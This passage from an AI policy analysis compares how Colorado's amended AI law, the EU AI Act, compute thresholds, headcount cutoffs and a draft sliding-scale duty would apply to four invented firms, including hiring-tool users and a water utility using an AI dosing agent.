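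It still works like a tier, because the duties depend on the use. They apply when a system's output plays more than a trivial part in a decision about someone's job, education, housing, credit, insurance, healthcare or public benefits, and affects the outcome. The deployer must then:

- tell people that it uses such a system, which it can do with a prominent public notice;
- within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain in plain language what part the system played and how to ask for more information;
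- tell the person how to correct inaccurate personal data;
- offer a human review, to the extent "commercially reasonable";
- keep records for three years.

Commentators disagree about whether the small-business exemption survived. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) reports that it did not. The text the Colorado General Assembly passed supports that view, because its definition of a deployer, its duties and its exceptions don't mention headcount or revenue. A 12-person firm that uses AI to rank job applicants must therefore give the same notices as a multinational.

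The exceptions in Colorado's law depend on the sector. Insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms count as complying in their insurance business. A lender can rely on the notice that federal law requires it to send to rejected borrowers, if that notice contains the same information. Most of the law doesn't apply to doctors, hospitals and others under federal health privacy rules, except when they hire staff. A dental practice would therefore owe the full set of obligations to applicants for its receptionist's job but only a general notice to its patients, unless it also used a system to decide who qualifies for financial assistance.

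The boundary of a tier can distort behaviour, much as the French threshold at 50 employees does. Colorado's duties cover a program that scores or ranks applicants but not one that only summarises their applications for a person to read. A vendor could remove the score and have the summary describe some candidates more favourably than others. The recruiter might choose the same people, but the deployer would claim that the duties did not apply. The attorney general may write rules with examples of what counts as material influence, and this seems a good example to include.

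Two of Colorado's rules for developers provide what the draft duty would need. A developer must tell its customers about material updates. The law also voids contract terms that make one party cover the other's liability for discrimination caused by the other's own conduct. Both rules apply regardless of either company's size.

### Human review that is "commercially reasonable"

The limit on human review is the closest either Colorado law comes to an undue hardship defence. The 2024 law required human review on appeal where it was technically feasible, which depends on the system. The new law requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which brings in cost. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, describes the right without this limit, so anyone relying on the summary would expect more than the law guarantees.

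The law does not define the phrase or specify whether the cost should be reasonable for a typical business or for the particular deployer. American courts argued over that distinction for a decade in disability cases. The attorney general has to adopt rules on this part of the law by January 1, 2027, and could use them to settle the matter.

*Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*, by the employment law firm Littler, argues that a hiring system may not be worth its cost if the employer must also run a parallel process for human review. In that case, the employer may have a reasonable argument that it need not offer the review.

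This argument rests on comparing the cost of a safeguard with what the system saves, so a rich employer could use it as easily as a poor one. Johns Hopkins could not have refused Searls an interpreter on that basis, because the ADA test depends on what the whole employer can afford. Oddly, Littler's reading also means that an employer whose system saves too little to pay for a safeguard would drop the safeguard and keep the system, when the obvious response is to stop using the system.

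Suppose the recruitment agency has revenue of $2 million and rejects 49,000 applicants a year. If 2% of them ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes of a recruiter's time at $40 an hour, the reviews cost about $13,000, or 0.7% of revenue. If 5% ask, they cost about $33,000, or 1.6%. Under the draft duty's 1% ceiling, the agency would have to offer full review in the first case. In the second, it could decline but would have to take the next-best measure it could afford. Colorado's phrase sets no such figure, although "to the extent" suggests that the agency should review as many cases as it reasonably can.

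Colorado also sets a high standard for the reviews that do take place. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to overturn the decision, look at the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. But only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so rejected applicants cannot sue under it. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee, so most small deployers are unlikely to hear from the state soon.

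### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates for the EU's risk tiers date from 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission expected a firm using a high-risk system to spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight, where the use required it. It expected the supplier of an average high-risk system, assumed to cost €170,000, to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification.

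Because the list of duties is fixed, these costs take a larger share of revenue at small firms. Oversight at €8,000 a year would take 0.4% of revenue at a firm that turns over €2 million and 2.7% at one that turns over €300,000. The figures leave out the cost of the assessment in Article 27, which was not in the Commission's proposal.

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), by Andrea Renda and colleagues, supplied the research behind the proposal. They estimated that full compliance for one €170,000 system would cost about €29,000, or 17%. A provider without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

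Benjamin Mueller (2021) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He also warned that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk system. Renda and two co-authors replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), explaining that the 17% applied only to companies that had not already met any of the requirements, and only to the minority of AI systems that are high-risk.

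The reply is convincing on the total, and Mueller's €400,000 has a further problem as a guide for deployers. It almost exactly equals the highest set-up cost for a quality management system plus one year's maintenance, and the final Act requires that system only of providers. A firm that buys a hiring program would mainly pay for oversight, perhaps a fiftieth of Mueller's figure. The same firm could face the larger bill if it turned a chatbot into a hiring tool, because it would then be a provider. A small business's costs depend far more on whether it is a provider or a deployer than on its headcount, and the 2026 relief for small providers matters most to firms that become providers in this way.

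These are all forecasts about a proposal that later changed, and nobody can check them against firms' accounts until the high-risk duties begin.

### The dentist and the impact assessment

Some critics object more to the kind of work these duties require than to the cost. Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, made this argument in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, against Colorado's first law and similar bills in other states. *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* starts with a situation that suits impact assessments, in which a bank wants to train a model on its past loans to predict who will repay. The purpose is clear, the old data may reflect discrimination, and the project is already slow and expensive, so a little more paperwork does no great harm.

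The essay then gives the example of a dentist with a small practice who asks a general-purpose model to help with invoices. Within a minute the model has completed the forms, written software to automate the rest, and proposed a pricing model that could raise revenue by 11% to 14%. The new prices might affect some groups of patients more than others, so the dentist would have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan. The assessment must state the system's purpose, intended uses and benefits. But she doesn't yet know what the model can do, and cannot find out by using it in the practice until she has written the assessment. If she asks the model to write the assessment, that use might need an assessment of its own.

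Ball expected larger firms to respond by planning all their AI use centrally, discouraging staff from experimenting, and sticking to outdated plans to avoid new paperwork. He proposed exempting generative foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, from these laws entirely. He also wanted the laws to cover only intentional discrimination.

One reader commented that a dentist who changed her business so much without understanding the system would be acting irresponsibly. The reader thought impact assessments might be a poor way to deal with that, but that having no required checks also seemed bad. Another reader suggested that the AI itself could monitor effects on protected groups and propose remedies, perhaps once a year.

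The first reply is strong because the essay's example combines uses with very different risks. Sending invoices faster hardly affects which patients get treatment, so the dentist could automate invoicing without an assessment. She would need one only for the pricing model, the part of the plan most likely to hurt someone. In the essay she has already tested the model on invented patient records. Before using the pricing model on anyone, she could also run it on last year's records and compare the results for different groups of patients.

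The essay also leaves out the exemption for small deployers. Most dental practices have fewer than 50 employees, but the dentist still might not have qualified, because she would be using a general-purpose model for a purpose its developer had probably never disclosed or assessed. Ball's criticism is therefore fairest for small firms that adapt general-purpose models, since the exemption was written with ready-made products in mind.

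A complete exemption for foundation models would go too far. A lender that used a chatbot to reject borrowers would have no duties, while a competitor that used a simple statistical formula would have all of them. Colorado's new law has a narrower exemption, which covers a system that answers questions in ordinary language if nobody markets or sets it up for decisions such as hiring and lending and its terms of use forbid such uses. The duties apply once a firm uses a chatbot to rank applicants.

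Wherever the law still requires an assessment, the problem of writing it too early remains. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting a firm first test a system on past or invented cases, and requiring the assessment only before the output affects a real person, so that the firm describes results it has seen. A small practice could do a short version of this in a day or two, and the vendor could supply the test cases.

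## Applying each approach to four deployers

The same firm can get different results under compute thresholds, size cutoffs, risk tiers and the draft duty. The four firms below are invented. Three of them bought the same AI program for ranking job applicants. The fourth, Firm D, runs water plants for small towns and bought an AI agent that controls how much of each chemical goes into the water.

| Firm | Staff | Yearly revenue | What the AI does | People affected each year |
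|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | $1.5 million | Ranks job applicants | 80 applicants |
| B | 400 | $80 million | Ranks job applicants | 6,000 applicants |
| C | 20,000 | $6 billion | Ranks job applicants | 300,000 applicants |
| D | 5 | $900,000 | Controls chemical dosing at six towns' plants | 40,000 residents |

Firm D is more plausible than it may seem. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a product that learns from a plant's operating records, and lists chemical dosing among its most promising uses because chemicals are a major expense for plants.

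### What a hiring audit costs

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get a yearly independent audit of their AI hiring tools for race and gender bias and to publish the results. Most auditors quote privately, but *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* (Langley, 2026) lists the fees of one firm, Bias Audit USA, which charges $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three. The same page puts the price of complex audits by large firms in the "low-to-mid five figures". Because this is a seller's page, it is good evidence of that firm's own fees but weaker evidence of what competitors charge.

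In 2024, SHRM, a professional body for human resources managers, reported a much higher figure from Pandologic, a recruitment software company that had paid for an audit of its own products. Pandologic said a similar audit could cost between $20,000 and $75,000.

The two prices probably cover different work. The city's law requires the auditor to calculate an *impact ratio* for each group, according to the finance magazine *CFO*. This is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool picks 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. An auditor with clean records can calculate this quickly. Pandologic's auditor also met with the product team, identified which models could introduce bias, and recreated how different customers used them.

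A firm that has never recorded its applicants' race or sex will pay more for the audit, because the auditor has to estimate them. Many employers avoid collecting this information so that nobody can accuse them of using it.

The $40,000 audit price in this example is invented, but it falls within Pandologic's range. The table shows each price as a share of revenue for each of the three employers.

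| Price of the audit | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,950 (published fee, one tool) | 0.13% | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| $20,000 (low end of Pandologic's range) | 1.3% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| $40,000 (used below) | 2.7% | 0.05% | 0.0007% |
| $75,000 (high end of Pandologic's range) | 5.0% | 0.09% | 0.001% |

These prices are for one audit. Langley notes that New York employers need a new audit after any significant change to the tool, such as retraining it or switching the underlying model. If the vendor made two such changes in a year, Firm A could face three $40,000 bills, totaling 8% of its revenue.

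### The three employers under the draft duty

Wrongly rejecting an applicant is a repairable harm, so the draft duty's 1% ceiling applies. The ceiling is $15,000 for Firm A, $800,000 for Firm B and $60 million for Firm C. The $40,000 audit exceeds only Firm A's ceiling, so A may decline it, while B and C must buy it.

Any ceiling from 0.05% to 2.6% would give the same result for all three firms, and A could decline the deeper kind of audit at every price Pandologic mentioned. A judge with no ceiling would find these cases harder to decide. The large employers that lost hardship cases were refusing to spend about 0.01% of their budgets or less. Firm C's cost is far below that level, but B's is five times that level and A's is more than 260 times. B would probably lose and A would probably win, though no ruling settles either case.

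Firm A must still take the most useful measure it can afford. The $1,950 audit would take only 0.13% of its revenue, but A would learn almost nothing from it. Suppose that half of A's 80 applicants are women and that the tool shortlists ten people. American regulators have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, although a former head of the EEOC called that threshold a "rule of thumb", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* (2023). With a shortlist of ten, a split of six to four already gives a ratio of 0.67, so only five men and five women would pass. A tool that picked among equally good applicants with no regard to sex would still fall below 0.8 about 74% of the time.

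Shea Brown, who runs an auditing firm, told CFO that small companies should push the requirement back to the vendor because they "won't have enough data to do a real audit". New York's rules let several employers rely on one audit if it includes their data, and let an auditor use other employers' records when a firm has too few of its own. Some vendors, including Harver and HireVue, took on the auditing themselves. Harver's chief data scientist argued that this made sense because a change to her algorithm would affect every client.

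Firm A's next-best measure is therefore to share the cost of an audit that the vendor commissions. If the vendor had only 25 customers, each would pay $3,000 for a $75,000 audit, which is 0.2% of A's revenue. That is a cautious estimate, since with 500 customers each would pay $150. The pooled audit would also be better for A than any it could buy alone, because it would draw on thousands of applications.

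It would still miss problems specific to A, such as a badly written job description that leads the tool to mark down good candidates. With 80 applications a year, a manager can look for such problems by reading the rejected applications.

### The dosing agent

The harm in Firm D's case could be much more serious. Too little disinfectant lets germs reach people's taps, and too much of some treatment chemicals can poison people. The regulator's list for this use might start with an independent safety test, in which engineers run the agent on a simulated plant with failed sensors, sudden storms and jammed pumps. No published price for such a test seems to exist, so the $150,000 figure here is invented.

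Repeating the test every year would cost D 16.7% of its revenue. Because people could die, the higher ceiling of 5% applies, but for D that is only $45,000. If the ceiling were the whole duty, D could sign a form, decline the test and move down the list. It might fit alarms and a device that shuts off a pump when the dose leaves a safe range, for perhaps $12,000, or 1.3% of revenue. It could then lawfully let an untested agent treat the water of 40,000 people. A water company with $10 million in revenue would have to test the same agent before using it, because the test would cost only 1.5% of its revenue.

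A pure sliding scale therefore lets the most dangerous of the four deployments go ahead untested because the firm responsible is the poorest. Raising the ceiling would not be a sensible fix, because it would have to reach 16.7% to cover Firm D. Applied to Firm A, that ceiling would let a regulator demand $250,000 a year.

The floor in the draft duty closes this gap. If the regulator's minimum checks include the safety test, D cannot hand control to the agent until someone has completed the test, whatever D's revenue. Until then, D's staff would keep setting the doses, and the towns would lose whatever the agent would have saved them. D could still run the agent in the background to recommend doses without controlling any pump, which would put nobody at risk and produce records that the testers could use.

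Water regulators already impose floors of this kind. The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires alarms at unattended plants that treat water for acute contaminants, which can make people ill after a short exposure. The alarms must warn of a failed chemical feeder or a chemical feed above or below the desired range. D's alarms at such a plant in Wisconsin would therefore not count as a substitute for a test, because the plant would need them anyway.

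D may be able to meet the floor without giving up the agent. Most of the test would probably concern the agent itself and give the same results at any plant. Under the draft's rule for dividing costs, the developer pays for that part. If it cost $120,000 and the developer passed this on equally to 40 customers like D, each would pay $3,000. D would also spend perhaps $30,000 on checks at its own six plants, for a total of $33,000, or 3.7% of its revenue. Even if D had to pay for everything, it could pass the cost on to the towns, at $3.75 per resident each year.

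### A cost-benefit test

A cost-benefit test needs a value for the audit as well as a price. Suppose an audit is worth $10 for each applicant the tool ranks, which is an invented figure like the rest. The audit would be worth $800 at Firm A, $60,000 at Firm B and $3 million at Firm C. Under this test, B and C should buy it for $40,000, and A should not.

Suppose D's safety test halves a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would do $60 million of damage. It would prevent $300,000 of expected harm each year, twice its price. On these figures, the cost-benefit test leads to the same results as the draft duty, including its floor. But nobody has good data for the $10 or the 1%, and the draft leaves the regulator to estimate both.

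### Compute and headcount

None of the four firms has trained a model, so they have no duties under the compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York. Extending the duties to firms that use models above the thresholds would not help. The vendor of Firm A's hiring tool may well have built it on one of the largest language models, in which case Firm A would owe duties for ranking 80 people. Firm D would owe none, because training an agent on pump and sensor records probably took a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations.

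A cutoff of 50 employees separates the firms more sensibly for hiring. It would require B and C, but not A, to buy the audit. But A would have no reason to pay $3,000, or anything, towards the vendor's audit, and D could run its agent without even an alarm.

California's rules on cybersecurity audits combine a revenue cutoff with a count of the people whose data a business handles. According to Workplace Privacy Report, a business with more than $26,625,000 in yearly revenue needs an audit if it also handles personal information about more than 250,000 Californian consumers or households, or sensitive information about more than 50,000 consumers. A business that makes at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information needs one whatever its size. B and C both exceed the revenue cutoff, but B's 6,000 applicants are far too few, and C's 300,000 would be enough only if most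 of them lived in California. For hiring software, this test is better than a headcount, but it would still miss D, whose agent can harm 40,000 people without holding any personal information about them.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* gives an idea of how much such cutoffs save small firms. The agency expected its package of cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and rules on automated decisions to cost a small business between $6,058 and $38,225 at first, then $16,377 a year. A typical business would pay $20,431 a year after the first year. If the package applied to everyone, the ongoing cost would be 1.1% of revenue at Firm A, 1.8% at D and 0.03% at B. A's cost would be slightly above the draft's 1% ceiling.

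### The European and Colorado tiers

Under the EU's AI Act, firms A, B and C, as deployers of a high-risk system, will all owe the same duties of oversight, monitoring, log-keeping and notice to applicants. If oversight costs €8,000 a year, the top of the European Commission's 2021 estimate, it would equal about 0.5% of revenue for a firm with A's income in euros, 0.01% for B and almost nothing for C. None of them would have to commission a bias audit, but the 2026 amendments make one easier by letting deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

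D's position is less certain. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes critical infrastructure as well as employment, as National Law Review notes, and the water supply is an example of critical infrastructure. However, infrastructure systems are high-risk only if they serve as "safety components". The amending regulation the European Union adopted in July 2026 narrows this term. A system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system meant only for automation, convenience or "performance optimisation" has no safety function.

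A provider that advertises its dosing agent as a way to save chemicals could therefore argue that the agent is outside the tier. A regulator would have a good reply, at least for disinfectant, since utilities add it to water to protect people's health. But the wording starts from the provider's description of its product, and a provider has an obvious interest in describing it as an optimiser. D had no say in that description, and its residents face the same danger however the product is described.

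If the agent does count as high-risk, its provider has to test and document it, and D has to assign competent people to oversee it. This puts most of the cost on the provider, which is better able to bear it, much as the draft duty would. D would not have to write the impact assessment required of private providers of public services, because that requirement excludes critical infrastructure.

Colorado's new law also treats the three employers alike, with no exemption for small deployers (Alston & Bird, 2026). It requires human review only where commercially reasonable, but that limit would hardly help Firm A. At 20 minutes a review and $40 an hour, the firm could review all 70 of its rejections for about $930, or 0.06% of revenue, and would struggle to call that commercially unreasonable.

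Firm D has no obligations in Colorado. The Colorado General Assembly defined the technology as something that processes personal data and produces output for decisions "concerning an individual", and the dosing agent does neither.

### The results together

| Approach | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding scale with no floor | $3,000 share of the vendor's audit | $40,000 audit | $40,000 audit | May use the agent untested, with alarms |
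| Draft duty (sliding scale with a floor) | $3,000 share of the vendor's audit, plus records and notices | $40,000 audit, plus records and notices | $40,000 audit, plus records and notices | May not use the agent until someone tests it |
| Cost-benefit test | No audit | $40,000 audit | $40,000 audit | $150,000 test |
| Compute threshold | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 50-employee cutoff | Nothing | $40,000 audit | $40,000 audit | Nothing |
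| EU risk tier | Oversight, logs and notices | Oversight, logs and notices | Oversight, logs and notices | Oversight and logs if the agent is a "safety component", otherwise almost nothing |
| Colorado | Notices, explanations, records and human review | Notices, explanations, records and human review | Notices, explanations, records and human review | Nothing |

### Changing the owner

Suppose that Firm C buys Firm A and leaves it to run as before, with the same 12 staff and the same 80 applicants. The draft duty counts the revenue of the whole group, so the cost of A's audit falls from 2.7% of revenue to 0.0007%, and A must have the audit. The extra expense would be small, because C already buys an audit of the same tool and can add A's records to it.

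Under the 50-employee cutoff, A stays exempt if the law counts only A's own staff, but loses the exemption if it counts the group's 20,012 employees. Being part of C's group would not change A's duties under Colorado or EU law, but it could raise A's maximum EU fine. An independent A, as a small firm, risks at most 3% of its turnover, or €45,000 if its revenue were in euros. That maximum could rise to €180 million if the regulator treated A and C as one company.

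A's duties grow after the sale even though the applicants and the tool stay the same, which may seem odd. The change is easier to justify for A than it would be for D. If C bought D instead, the $150,000 test would cost 0.0025% of the group's revenue, so even the scale without a floor would require it. Residents of the six towns would then get tested water treatment because D had a new owner. With the floor, they would get it whether or not D was sold.

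### Changing the number of people affected

If Firm A were a recruitment agency like the one described earlier, ranking 50,000 people a year, the audit would be worth $500,000 at $10 an applicant. The firm, with revenue of $1.5 million, could still decline it under the 1% ceiling.

The vendor's audit would cover part of the gap, but an agency like this probably sets up the tool in its own way for many jobs, and those settings need checking too. Drafters could raise the ceiling as the number of people affected grows, for example to 3% for any system that ranks more than 5,000 people a year. The agency would then have to buy the audit, which would cost 2.7% of its revenue. Firm A, with its 80 applicants, would keep the lower ceiling, and nothing would change for Firm B because the audit already costs it so little.

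### Changing how long a test lasts

The $150,000 safety test costs Firm D 16.7% of its annual revenue only if D has to repeat it every year. Spread over a three-year contract, it would cost $50,000 a year, or 5.6% of revenue, and D could still decline it under a scale with no floor. Spread over four years, it would cost $37,500 a year, or 4.2%, and D would have to pay for it.

One extra year on a contract could decide whether anybody tests the agent. D could sign for three years to stay above the ceiling, and a regulator would struggle to prove that this was the reason. The calculation also relies on the test staying valid for the whole contract, which is doubtful for an agent that keeps learning from the plants it runs.
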